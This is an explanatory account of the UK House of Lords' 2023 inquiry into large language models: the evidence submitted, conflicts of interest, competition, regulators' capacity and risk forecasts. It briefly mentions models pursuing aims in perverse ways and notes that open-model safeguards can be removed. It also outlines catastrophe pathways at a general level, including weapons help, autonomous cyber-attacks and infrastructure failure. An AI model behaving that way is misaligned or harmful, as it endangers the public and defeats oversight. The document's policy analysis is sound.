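# The 2023 House of Lords inquiry into large language models: the call for evidence, the submissions and their effect

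## How the inquiry worked, what it asked and who answered

In July 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, opened an inquiry into large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The committee, chaired by the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell of Beeston, invited written submissions, questioned 41 witnesses in public and published its findings on 2 February 2024 as *Large language models and generative AI*. AI developers, investors, regulators, publishers, academics and a few AI safety researchers tried to shape those findings.

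Developers build an LLM by training software on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict which words are likely to follow others. This ability lets the model draft documents, translate, summarise and write computer code. Because it generates plausible text with no built-in check on facts, it sometimes produces convincing falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

### What a Lords committee can and cannot do

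A select committee is a group of members whom the House appoints to investigate a subject and report on it. The Communications and Digital Committee is a standing select committee that covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries. It cannot make law, and its recommendations do not bind the government.

Under the House of Lords' *companion to standing orders 2022*, the House's procedural handbook, committees may "send for persons, papers and records", though witnesses ordinarily attend voluntarily. A committee issues a summons only as a last resort, when a witness has refused repeated invitations and their evidence is vital. It cannot compel anyone outside UK jurisdiction, which is a real limit because most of the leading developers are American.

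The 2017 edition of the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings* describes how an inquiry ends. The chair presents a draft, and the text that a majority accepts becomes the report. Members who disagree can propose amendments but cannot publish a minority report. The government has undertaken to reply in writing, within two months if possible. The House may then debate the report on a neutral motion to "take note" of it, which commits nobody to the recommendations.

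Written evidence is a submission that the committee accepts and publishes under a number, in this inquiry from LLM0001 to LLM0120. Oral evidence is what witnesses say at a hearing, and the committee publishes it as a transcript with numbered questions.

### The setting in mid-2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When Stowell opened the first hearing on 12 September 2023, she gave ChatGPT's arrival as one reason for focusing on LLMs rather than AI as a whole, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). She hoped a narrow inquiry would serve as a case study for other parts of the field.

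Government policy was also new. In March 2023 ministers had published the AI White Paper, a plan for existing regulators to apply five principles to AI in their own sectors. The principles would have no new legal force, and teams inside government, called central functions, would support and co-ordinate the regulators. In *written evidence (LLM0074)*, Bean, Kirk and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute called this a "vertical" approach and thought it sound in theory, because the harms from LLMs are so varied. They added that the government had since given little detail about the central functions, which made the plan hard to judge.

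A House of Commons committee was examining the governance of AI in the same parliamentary session as the Lords inquiry, and the Lords cited that committee's interim report. The law firm Covington (2023) therefore slightly overstated the case when it described the Lords inquiry as Parliament's first initiative to evaluate the White Paper approach.

The prime minister's office wanted the UK to become a world centre for AI safety. The country hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 (UK government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023), in the middle of the committee's hearings.

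### The six questions

The call for evidence, which the committee reprinted as Appendix 3 of its report, set a horizon of one to three years and asked six questions, most of them with subsidiary parts:

1. How will LLMs develop over three years, and what would make forecasts more reliable?
2. What are the greatest opportunities and risks in that period, and how should people think about risk here?
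3. Does the AI White Paper, together with other government policy, deal adequately with LLMs, or do they need rules of their own? What follows if open-source models proliferate?
4. Do regulators have the expertise and resources to respond?
5. Which regulatory and non-regulatory options exist, how would they work, at what stage of a system's life would they do most good, and how can policymakers avoid unintended consequences?
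6. How does the UK's approach compare with those of the EU, the US and China, how far should international competition affect regulation, and is divergence likely?

The main regulators in question 4 were Ofcom (communications), the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) and the Financial Conduct Authority. Open models, whose parts a developer publishes for others to use and change, appeared only as a subsidiary part of question 3. The report covered them in the same chapter as regulatory capture.

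The three-year horizon favoured contributors with immediate concerns, such as publishers whose articles were already in training data. Researchers worried about much more capable systems had to argue that the danger might arrive within that time. The introduction to the call left room for such arguments by mentioning experts who saw a "credible and growing risk of harm", industry figures who wanted to pause new releases, and the possibility that models would find perverse ways of achieving their aims. But in the committee's press notice at the launch, *How will AI large language models shape the future* (2023), Stowell, the chair, warned against letting "the most scary of predictions" distract from more pressing concerns. Seven months later the committee wrote that worries about existential risk were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. Stowell therefore had at least part of that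 conclusion in mind before any evidence arrived.

None of the six questions was about copyright, and the introduction had only one sentence on it, which said that intellectual property rights over training data were uncertain. The report still had a full chapter on the subject. The committee's remit over the creative industries made that likely, and its members had urged ministers in January 2023 to pause a plan for a wider copyright exception. Contributors also raised copyright when answering the questions. OpenUK, which represents open-source technology businesses, argued in its answer to question 1, on how LLMs would develop, that developers must be free to train on publicly available UK data.

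### From the call to the last visit

The committee published the call for evidence on 7 July 2023. UK Parliament's *Large language models*, the inquiry's official page, gives the deadline as 11:59pm on 5 September. The committee began hearings a week later and held 13 sessions, the last on 28 November, covering 145 numbered questions. The last witnesses were Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, and two of the department's officials.

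On 14 September Stowell wrote to ten regulators about AI. Parliament's dated list of the inquiry's documents, also titled *Large language models*, shows that the letters went to the four named in the call and six others: the Prudential Regulation Authority (banks and insurers), the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, Ofqual (examinations), the Advertising Standards Authority and the Solicitors Regulation Authority. All ten replied in October.

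After the hearings, members went to the London offices of Intuit, an American business software company, on 5 December for a roundtable with small firms about how they used AI. On 12 December they saw demonstrations by Google's health team and then met staff and start-up founders at University College London, who talked about doctoral funding and the attraction of American investment. The committee reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence in all. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, advised it on technical matters throughout the inquiry.

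The committee accepted at least two late submissions. The Advertising Association (2023) sent its answer on 12 September, a week after the deadline, and Carnegie UK (2023), a foundation known for its work on online safety law, began its submission by apologising for being late.

OpenAI responded even later. It was due to give oral evidence on 21 November, four days after its board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but no one from the company attended. Stowell told the hearing that she expected the company to honour its commitment before the inquiry ended (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). OpenAI's *written evidence (LLM0113)* is dated 5 December, three months after the deadline. It answers a different set of four questions, on future development, catastrophic risk, regulation and copyright. The hearings had ended by then, so members could not question the company in public about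 its answers.

LLM0114, from the Californian venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, can be dated only roughly. The evidence numbers do not strictly follow date order. OpenUK's *written evidence (LLM0115)*, from 13 November, has a higher number than OpenAI's but is three weeks older. Even so, LLM0098 to LLM0107 belong to the ten regulators that replied in October, which suggests that anything numbered above them is no earlier. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, places the firm's statement to Parliament after a briefing it gave the US president in 2023. *Lies and deception*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, dates what appears to be the same document to November of that year. Andreessen Horowitz therefore probably wrote at least eight weeks after the deadline.

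### Who gave evidence

Appendix 2 of the committee's report names everyone who contributed. The table sorts the main ones by kind.

| Kind | Written evidence | Oral evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that build or host models | Google DeepMind (LLM0095), Meta (LLM0093), Microsoft (LLM0087), OpenAI (LLM0113), Stability AI (LLM0078), Hugging Face (LLM0019) | All of these except OpenAI; also IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Mozilla.ai |
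| Investors and business groups | Andreessen Horowitz (LLM0114), Startup Coalition (LLM0089), OpenUK (LLM0115), Confederation of British Industry (LLM0069) | Air Street Capital, techUK |
| Publishers, creators and licensing bodies | Publishers Association (LLM0067, LLM0117), RELX (LLM0064), Financial Times (LLM0034), Guardian Media Group (LLM0108), DMG Media (LLM0068), Getty Images (LLM0054), Warner Music Group (LLM0023), Society of Authors (LLM0044) | Publishers Association, RELX |
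| Government and regulators | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (LLM0079, LLM0116, LLM0120), Ofcom (LLM0080, LLM0104), Information Commissioner's Office (LLM0006, LLM0103), Competition and Markets Authority (LLM0100) | All of these; also the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the Frontier AI Taskforce and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser |
| Universities and learned bodies | Alan Turing Institute (LLM0081), Oxford Internet Institute (LLM0074), Royal Academy of Engineering (LLM0063), Royal Statistical Society (LLM0055) | Alan Turing Institute; professors including Stuart Russell, Neil Lawrence and Wendy Hall |
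| Charities and policy research groups | Epoch (LLM0002), Open Data Institute (LLM0083), Full Fact (LLM0058), Carnegie UK (LLM0096) | Ada Lovelace Institute |

The creative industries sent about 28 of the 119 listed submissions (there is no LLM0012), from publishers, unions, music companies, picture agencies and licensing bodies. Companies that build or host models sent six. The committee had not asked about copyright, but it received a lot of written evidence on the subject. Of the 41 witnesses who appeared in person, nine came from companies that build or host models and two from publishers, so the developers had far more time to make their case and take questions.

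Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave no evidence, although Claude appears in the report's chart of example products. Nor did the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit behind a widely signed statement of May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, or the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group founded in Oxford. The committee cited published work by both research bodies. Appendix 2 lists only contributors, so it does not show whether these organisations declined an invitation, never received one or did not reply to the open call.

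Safety research reached the committee mainly through four sources. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, sent forecasts of how fast models would grow. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, submitted written evidence and supplied two witnesses. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, appeared at a hearing; the committee also listed it as having submitted written evidence, but gave no evidence number. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about losing control of advanced AI, gave only oral evidence, on a panel with the developer Cohere and two security and fact-checking firms. Publishers, by comparison, made 28 submissions. The safety case depended heavily on a few people and on what members and staff read for themselves.

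### The members and their interests

The committee had 13 members, and Appendix 1 of the report carries their declarations of interest. Several had ties to culture and publishing:

- Baroness Featherstone had formerly worked in the creative industries.
- Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie sat on the boards of Creative Scotland and the British Library.
- Lord Hall of Birkenhead chaired an orchestra and a start-up making documentaries.
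- Baroness Wheatcroft chaired the appointments and oversight committee of the Financial Times, which gave evidence.

The Bishop of Leeds and Lord Lipsey were trustees of a literature charity and a music trust respectively.

Members declared fewer ties to technology. Lord Kamall was an unpaid adviser to the Startup Coalition, which gave evidence to the inquiry, and had sat on a techUK committee. Lord Hall advised a cloud software company, and Lord Young of Norwood Green once had professional dealings with BT, which also gave evidence. Nobody declared a post with an LLM developer, and Stowell declared no relevant interests.

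Wooldridge's position was the most delicate. The adviser was also director of foundational AI research at the Alan Turing Institute, and agreed not to disclose information about the inquiry or do policy work on its core topics while it lasted. Wooldridge also sat on the scientific advisory board of Mind Foundry, an AI company that submitted evidence (LLM0030), but the published safeguards cover only the Turing. None of this shows that an interest changed a conclusion, though the declarations do show that the committee had inside knowledge of the creative industries and knew AI companies mostly as witnesses.

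The committee published its report on 2 February 2024. The government responded on 2 May, a month later than the usual two-month target. Peers debated the report on 21 November in *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

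## Evidence on market power, company influence and regulators' capacity

Developers took up much of the hearings. Some kept their models private and sold access to them, while others published theirs for anyone to download and change. Each group favoured rules that would suit its own business, and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee devoted a chapter of its report to their disagreement.

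### Open and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they hold what the model has learned. Developers of closed models keep the weights and let customers use the model only as a service, while developers of open-access models publish them, sometimes with the code and training data. The committee reprinted a scale that includes several steps between the two. On it, Google's PaLM was fully closed, OpenAI's GPT-3 was available through a cloud service, and anyone could download BLOOM, from the research project BigScience. Irene Solaiman, who drew up the scale, also gave evidence for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

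Publishing a model's weights makes it much cheaper for other firms to enter the market. Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, told the committee that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train and develop. A small firm that starts from a published model avoids most of that expense. Stability AI adapted Meta's Llama 2 within days of its release, and users downloaded the adapted model about 300,000 times in a month.

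Open models also create a security problem. Google DeepMind wrote that their users can get round any safeguards and that "the proliferation of capabilities is irreversible". A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its closed model can withdraw or repair the model, but nobody can recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The Royal Academy of Engineering added that many models would be on overseas servers, where British regulators would struggle to reach them.

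Google and Microsoft both told the committee that they generally supported openness but wanted more safeguards for powerful models. Both had a commercial interest in this position, because Google develops closed models, Microsoft backs OpenAI, and restrictions on powerful open models would hold back competitors that give theirs away. Their argument therefore needs checking, but it is sound, because a published model is difficult to recall regardless of who makes the point. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, had a similar worry. He would have been "very much in favour" of open models if they could stay at their current level, but feared what malicious people would do with the next generation.

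The case for openness came mostly from organisations that depended on it:

- Meta and Stability AI released open models themselves. Meta stressed that outside developers could find and fix faults, and Stability AI stressed competition.
- Hugging Face said that openness made models more transparent and let a wider community improve them.
- Mozilla.ai, a company that works on open AI, described a "virtuous circle" in which cheaper access lets more people experiment.
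- OpenUK said that "open" covers products as different as cars and lorries, so rules should distinguish between them.

Getty Images, which earns its money by licensing pictures, did not want open models to escape obligations that applied to closed ones.

Neil Lawrence holds a Cambridge professorship named after DeepMind, yet he told the committee that big technology companies wanted closed systems because they did not want to be disrupted. He said open-source software had once allowed Google to compete with Microsoft. He also warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". The committee quoted those words in its report but left out the rest of his sentence, in which he said there were also serious points about security and bad actors.

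The committee backed neither side. It noted that hackers, spies or disgruntled employees can also leak or steal closed models, and that a market with only closed models would concentrate power and create single points of failure. It considered a ban on open models disproportionate and probably ineffective. It asked the AI Safety Institute, which the government had set up in November 2023 to test advanced models, to find ways of tracking models after release and to review when publishing code, weights and training data is safe.

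The make-up of British industry was also a reason to favour a mixture. Of about 3,170 AI companies in the UK, 88 per cent were small or very small, and few were likely to build their own LLM. Such firms have more to gain from adapting other people's models than from competing to train the largest one.

### How one request reached the report

At the first hearing the Bishop of Leeds asked what the government should do over the next one to three years. Brooks's first recommendation was "making open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". He said the digital economy had ended up with one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud providers, and that AI could go the same way. He also wanted sustained investment in computing and research, and clear rules that would let developers train models in the UK.

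In paragraph 35 of its report, the committee quotes the first request under Brooks's name. In paragraph 41, it recommends that the government "make market competition an explicit policy objective". The committee added that regulation should not stifle low-risk open-access providers, but that the objective did not mean favouring open models over closed ones, or the reverse.

The quotation is stronger evidence of a link than similar wording alone would be. The committee clearly considered the request and reused part of it, but dropped "open innovation", the part that most favoured Stability AI. Brooks may have supplied only the wording for something the committee would have recommended anyway, since the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wanted both open and closed models at the frontier, and OpenUK, Lawrence and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were all worried about dominant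 companies. On training data, the committee largely sided with rightsholders against developers such as Stability AI.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules are shaped to suit the companies they govern instead of the public. The committee thought lobbying could cause it, but that it could also happen without any pressure. Officials who lack technical knowledge may come to depend on a small pool of private experts, or one view may become so dominant inside government that nobody challenges it, which the committee called groupthink. Capture could lead to a safety requirement so expensive that only the largest developers can meet it.

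The committee had little direct evidence of regulatory capture in Britain. It cited press reports that technology companies were funding the salaries of US congressional staff who worked on AI policy. It noted that both camps had formed lobbies, with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic leading the Frontier Model Forum and Meta and IBM backing the AI Alliance. It also recorded complaints that the builders of the most powerful models were dominating the debate about safety. None of this is an example of a company shaping a British rule to its advantage, so the committee's finding that the risk was "real and growing" is a judgement about the conditions in which capture happens.

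Some of those who warned about market power had a financial interest in the issue. Andreessen Horowitz warned that large AI companies must not be allowed to form a "government-protected cartel" on the basis of speculative claims about risk. The firm invests in technology start-ups, which gain if lawmakers distrust rules that favour established companies. The committee's report cites its submission in at least eight footnotes, on subjects ranging from competition to the design of safety tests. That is a lot for one late submission, though a footnote shows only that the committee found the material useful.

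Ian Hogarth gave better evidence of the government's dependence on private expertise. Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, became chair in June 2023 of the government team soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. He told the committee that when he arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a doctorate to advise the secretary of state. Eleven weeks later the taskforce had ten specialists, although private employers were offering such people ten times what the government paid.

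Hogarth wanted this expertise inside government so that companies would stop "marking their own homework". But many of the people who had it worked for those companies, so hiring them reduced the government's reliance on the companies' own assessments but risked giving the companies influence inside government. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, pointed out that the taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Hogarth replied that national security had to come first, that more appointments would follow, and that one board member was a practising GP.

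When the committee asked Camrose what DSIT was doing to prevent regulatory capture, he spoke of removing barriers for smaller companies but suggested no new safeguards. The committee then proposed several. DSIT and the regulators could measure how new policies and standards affected competition, appoint people to argue against proposals before adopting them (known as red teaming), and give officials more technical training. They could also publish draft technical standards and benchmarks for consultation, so that companies not involved in drafting them could object.

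### Ian Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had been an active investor in AI companies, some of which were directly affected by the policy he would now lead. When DSIT announced his appointment, it said he had agreed to measures that included selling personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. In September he told the committee that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior civil servant. He said there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares to take an unpaid job. Stowell suggested that publishing the steps would protect him. He welcomed the idea but saw reason to wait until the sales were complete.

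Stowell wrote to Munby on 22 September. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and would stay private. Four months after the appointment, they were still "putting in place appropriate mitigations" for each holding. Munby offered a meeting, and the committee discussed the matter with her in private. Stowell wrote again on 30 November.

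In its report, the committee praised Hogarth's public service and said it was reassured by how seriously the government took such conflicts of interest. It said there was "no suggestion of a link" between his investments, his appointment and the later changes in government policy. But it criticised DSIT for releasing too little about the measures to address the conflicts and for setting no deadline for publicly confirming that they were complete. It recommended that the government describe the measures for every high-profile AI role and confirm their completion within six months of the appointment.

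By that standard, the confirmation for Hogarth was due in December 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology first published *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024) on 14 October 2024 and added his declaration four days later. By then he had been in the post for 16 months, counting from the start date in the department's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025).

### What the regulators had to work with

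The AI White Paper relied on the UK's roughly 90 existing regulators. At a parliamentary hearing, one witness said that an LLM writing poetry poses different risks from one recommending medical treatment, and that existing regulators may be the best people to judge each case. The plan would work only if those regulators could examine the technology, so the committee asked ten of them about their staff.

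The committee published their answers as an indicative overview, in full-time equivalents. The regulators did not all count in the same way.

| Regulator | AI governance or regulation specialists | Data and technical staff | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 0 dedicated; 20+ on related work | 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts | Recruiting |
| Information Commissioner's Office | 9 | "A much larger number" on AI-related issues | Under review |
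| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 | 0 data scientists | Wants data scientists but has limited funding |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 0, though many staff work on AI projects | 9 data scientists, 3 data engineers, 20 technologists | 3 AI specialists, 5 data scientists, 3 data engineers |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 1.5 | 2 data scientists | 3 AI specialists, 14 digital and technology posts |
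| Ofqual | 0 | A range of data experts | Under review |
| Bank of England and Prudential Regulation Authority | 1.5 | 82 data scientists, plus machine-learning experts | None |
| Financial Conduct Authority | None listed; 3 in its AI Lab | 75+ data scientists | None |
| Solicitors Regulation Authority | 0 | 3 data scientists | Under review |
| Advertising Standards Authority | 0 | 5 data scientists | 2 data scientists in 2024 |

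The ten regulators had the equivalent of 12 full-time specialists in AI governance or regulation, nine of them at the Information Commissioner's Office. They had far more data scientists, but many of these had other jobs. Most of the Bank of England's 82, for example, worked on monetary policy or in the Prudential Regulation Authority. The Equality and Human Rights Commission was probably in the worst position. It expected growing problems with biased systems, but it had no specialists and too little money to pursue legal remedies. The medicines regulator reported that demand was outgrowing its capacity.

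The central functions were supposed to make up for some of this by assessing risks across sectors, looking out for new ones and helping regulators apply the five principles consistently. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute told the committee that the co-ordination teams were particularly important because difficult problems could otherwise fall outside every regulator's remit. The Royal Academy of Engineering gave accuracy, interpretability and bias as examples of problems that no single regulator was directly responsible for.

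Eight months after the White Paper, the regulators still did not know what was happening with the government's central functions. Yih-Choung Teh of Ofcom was unsure what shape they would take, and Stephen Almond of the Information Commissioner's Office said regulators were "keen to see progress". DSIT told the committee that the central functions had 23 staff, with 10 evaluating risk and 13 working on analysis, regulatory co-ordination and delivery. The committee called the pace "inadequate" and blamed the government's choice of priorities.

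The regulators' legal powers also varied, so more staff would not have solved everything. Several could neither require developers to hand over information nor examine an AI system where it was in use. For example, the equality regulator might suspect that a recruitment tool discriminates, but the employer using it may know little about the underlying model. The regulator might then have to seek answers through the company that supplied it, and the committee doubted how well that would work.

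The committee therefore recommended a standard set of powers for the main regulators. Regulators would be able to demand information about AI processes and carry out three kinds of audit: technical audits of the code and data, empirical audits of what a system does in practice, and governance audits of how an organisation manages it. The committee also wanted penalties large enough to deter serious wrongdoing. Under existing sanctions, the same failure might bring a heavy penalty in one sector and very little in another. It asked the central functions to publish joint guidance on problems outside any regulator's remit.

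### The government's answers and what followed

Within a week of the committee's report, the government announced £10 million to "jumpstart" regulators' AI capabilities. Tarran (2024), in *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities*, asked whether this would satisfy critics who thought ministers were too slow. Split evenly among 90 regulators, it would have come to about £110,000 each. The money was part of the government's reply to its White Paper consultation, which had begun long before the committee reported, so the timing is poor evidence that the committee secured it. In the same reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK Government also announced a new team to assess risks across sectors and a pilot advice service run by regulators.

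The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, sent the formal response with a letter dated 17 April 2024. Donelan (2024) admitted that the £10 million was not a "fix all" and said the government was looking at more flexible pay for specialists. She promised a review of gaps in regulators' powers, but not the standard powers the committee had asked for. She said the risk team was running and formal co-ordination between regulators would come next. The committee had also asked for an update on staffing, and Donelan described the professions on the risk team but did not say how many people it had.

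On competition, Donelan pointed to a bill that would give the CMA new powers over digital markets. She agreed that open-source AI was good for competition and promised that any rules for highly capable models would be "nuanced" and "targeted". She said people joining the AI Safety Institute's research unit already had to declare conflicts of interest.

Stowell replied on 2 May, the day the committee published the response. Stowell (2024) repeated the request to make competition an explicit objective and explained that this meant officials should consider competition whenever they designed or reviewed a policy or standard, and people inside and outside government should test their conclusions. She was "disappointed" that the government had made no public commitment to stronger safeguards against capture, which she thought had to go "beyond declaring interests".

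On 16 May Donelan (2024) replied that competition was already a core objective of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation, and that ministers would consider the effect on competition before legislating on AI. Stowell got the principle in a general digital policy, but not the routine checks on AI standards and decisions that she had described. On capture, Donelan said the government had reduced its reliance on outsiders by building a team "with experience from leading AI companies". This addressed the worry about missing expertise but did little about groupthink, since the new officials came from the companies whose influence concerned the committee.

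The bill became law later in 2024 as the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The Coalition for App Fairness' *An Open Letter to the UK Government* (May 2026) urged ministers and the CMA to use the Act quickly, before dominant companies used their operating systems, browsers and search engines to extend their dominance into AI. The coalition represents app developers in dispute with Apple and Google, so it has an interest in tougher action, but its complaint closely resembles the warning Brooks gave in 2023.

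The review of regulators' powers passed to the next government. In *Governance of AI*, a House of Commons committee welcomed the review and said that completing it and acting on the results must be a priority after the election. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 set up a Regulatory Innovation Office to help regulators update their rules, approve products faster and work together. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the government also kept the central risk team within DSIT. Neither body gives regulators the common audit powers or penalties that the Lords recommended. It is unclear how much more money regulators had received for AI by late 2026.

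## Evidence on future capabilities, danger and safety testing

The call for evidence began with the question of how fast LLMs would improve, which partly determined how much new regulation they needed. The research group Epoch and Ian Hogarth, the chair of the government's AI taskforce, gave the most precise answers.

### Forecasts for the next three years

Epoch estimated that developing a leading model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion within three years, six to thirty times the figure Ben Brooks of Stability AI had given for GPT-4. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited this estimate in its report. Epoch also expected developers to exhaust the public supply of high-quality material, such as books, news and scientific articles, in the same period. They would then have to use poorer sources or find new techniques. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind said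 researchers were already working on synthetic (machine-generated) training data, but thought it could also degrade the information available to everyone.

Hogarth told the committee that the compute (computing power) available to train a given model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade and might grow by a factor of up to a million in the next. His main reason was that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion in ten years, and he also saw a race between companies and between countries. He said that if he had to choose, he would call the technology underhyped, because people do not intuitively think in exponentials. Brooks replied that this attention to ever-larger models overlooked small ones that could run on a phone. Both trends could happen at once, and the committee included both in its own forecast.

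The committee also wrote that "some automation of model development may occur", meaning the use of AI to build AI. It said this could speed up parts of the work significantly, but with fewer people involved. It saw a "realistic possibility" of sudden leaps in what models could do, and said these were hard to predict because better inputs do not improve problem-solving in a regular way.

### Three judgements about danger

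The committee compared dangers using a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public assessment of the most serious risks facing the UK.

| Level | Cost to the economy, in pounds | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Tens of billions | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 |
| Significant | Billions | Up to 1,000 | Up to 2,000 |
| Moderate | Hundreds of millions | Up to 200 | Up to 400 |
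| Limited | Tens of millions | Up to 40 | Up to 80 |
| Minor | Millions | Up to 8 | Up to 17 |

The 2017 WannaCry cyber-attack, which affected 30 per cent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million, would count as "limited" on the scale if judged by its economic cost. The scale has no level for existential risk, meaning a threat to human life across the world, so the committee discussed that separately.

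The committee first judged that LLMs would mainly make existing crimes easier and cheaper over the next three years, with minor to moderate effects. It was most concerned about cyber-attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told the committee that his firm saw almost no direct evidence of AI in the attacks it dealt with. In the firm's own research, LLMs made attackers slightly more efficient and slightly more capable. Lyric Jain, whose company Logically tracks disinformation, was more worried. He said Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 US election, which cost at least $10 million, could now be copied for about $1,000. Jain sells protection against disinformation, but his point about cost doesn't depend on that, since generating text had plainly become very cheap.

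Second, the committee judged that a catastrophe was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out. It described three ways one might happen. A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, it might carry out destructive cyber-attacks with little human direction, or it might fail suddenly after an operator had connected it to a system such as the electricity network.

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, explained why nobody could give much warning of such an event. She told the committee that she could describe in detail how a single case of swine flu might become a pandemic, so scientists know what to watch for. For AI there was no "engineer's description" of the steps between existing models and a catastrophe, so there were no agreed warning indicators. OpenAI agreed that the measurement of such risks was "still nascent". The committee called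 this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the possible steps and their warning signs as an immediate priority. This lack of knowledge also weakens the committee's own judgement that a catastrophe is unlikely, because it is difficult to be confident of that without knowing what would come before one.

In its third and most confident judgement, the committee thought it "almost certain" that existential risks would not materialise within three years and "highly likely" that they would not within ten. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the developer Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from LLMs, and certainly none that needed a national response like those to nuclear proliferation or climate change. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that existing capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat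 would require.

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, partly agreed with Blunsom about the models of 2023. He thought LLMs were "a piece of the puzzle" of superintelligence and that the largest missing piece was long-term planning in the real world. A person who decides to attend a committee meeting does not plan every footstep, but works out the details along the way. He said AI systems could not yet do this, and many research groups were working on the problem. Some of his colleagues, he said, thought there might be "as little as five years" to work out what to do. He was more conservative, but could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years. The committee's report quoted his remark about 20 years but not the one about five.

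Neither remark supports much confidence about the next ten years. Blunsom and the Oxford researchers were mainly describing LLMs as they existed, so their remarks are better evidence for the three-year judgement than for the ten-year one. The committee also cited surveys in which some people in the industry gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035, but human-level AI would not necessarily cause a disaster.

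At a later hearing, Lord Lipsey, a member of the committee, said that people take the possibility of a huge meteor hitting the earth seriously, even though it is very unlikely, because the result would be so terrible. He wondered whether ministers had avoided the same question about AI. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, assured him that AI would not massacre humanity in their lifetimes. Her answer addressed the probability, but not how much effort a very small chance of extinction deserves. The committee did not settle this in its report either. It told the government to "monitor all eventualities" without letting them distract from immediate risks and opportunities.

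### Had the government become too focused on safety?

Hall had co-chaired a review of UK AI strategy in 2017 and sat on the AI Council, an advisory body that the government disbanded in 2023. She told the committee that since March the government had been looking down a "tunnel" of safety and security risks. She thought this work was worthwhile, but she also thought that training, education and industry's use of AI were slipping. The Open Data Institute complained that the agenda for the AI Safety Summit reflected a narrow view of risk, shaped largely by big technology companies.

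The taskforce's history supports them. In April 2023 ministers gave it £100 million to build British capability in AI and encourage people to use safe models. By September they had renamed it and described its role as evaluating the risks of frontier AI. When it became the AI Safety Institute in November, its work on wider use of AI in public services moved elsewhere in DSIT.

Hogarth called this "a sequencing challenge". Officials were hearing about potentially serious increases in cyber and biological risk, so he wanted to deal with those before turning to opportunities. McLean understood why people thought the government had changed direction, since preparing for the summit had taken up so much of the summer. But she said officials were still balancing immediate harms, longer-term dangers and "massive opportunities". Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, admitted that the government's tone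 had veered between innovation and risk, and said he hoped to give them equal emphasis in future.

The spending figures support McLean. In the government's response to the report, Michelle Donelan listed £1.5 billion committed to computing facilities in 2023 and £100 million for the Institute. She was defending her own record, and the Institute could use some of those computers too, but most of the money was clearly not going to safety. The shift was mainly in what ministers talked about and whom they asked for advice.

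The committee concluded that attention had moved "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". It asked for a more positive vision, more support for responsible innovation, and ethicists and social scientists among the Institute's advisers. When Stowell had asked whether the taskforce needed a broader agenda, Hall had said that would be "the wrong thing to do" and instead proposed a new AI council to oversee the whole strategy. She acknowledged that having served on the previous council might bias her.

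### Mandatory tests and the call to rebalance

The same report asked the government to do much more about high-stakes safety. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the government early access to their models, but the committee thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary agreements in the long term. OpenAI's board had just dismissed Sam Altman, which showed how quickly the leaders who made such promises could change. The government had no testing agreements with Chinese companies and no clear way to make a developer withdraw a dangerous model.

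The committee therefore recommended mandatory tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. Developers would share the results with the government, which could require them to follow safety recommendations. The government could also suspend a release, order a recall or tell websites to remove a model that threatened public safety. The Institute would decide which models to test, using a mixture of measures such as computing power, cost and capability. The committee thought capability was probably the best measure and the hardest to use. It also wanted the rules not to create barriers for open-access developers.

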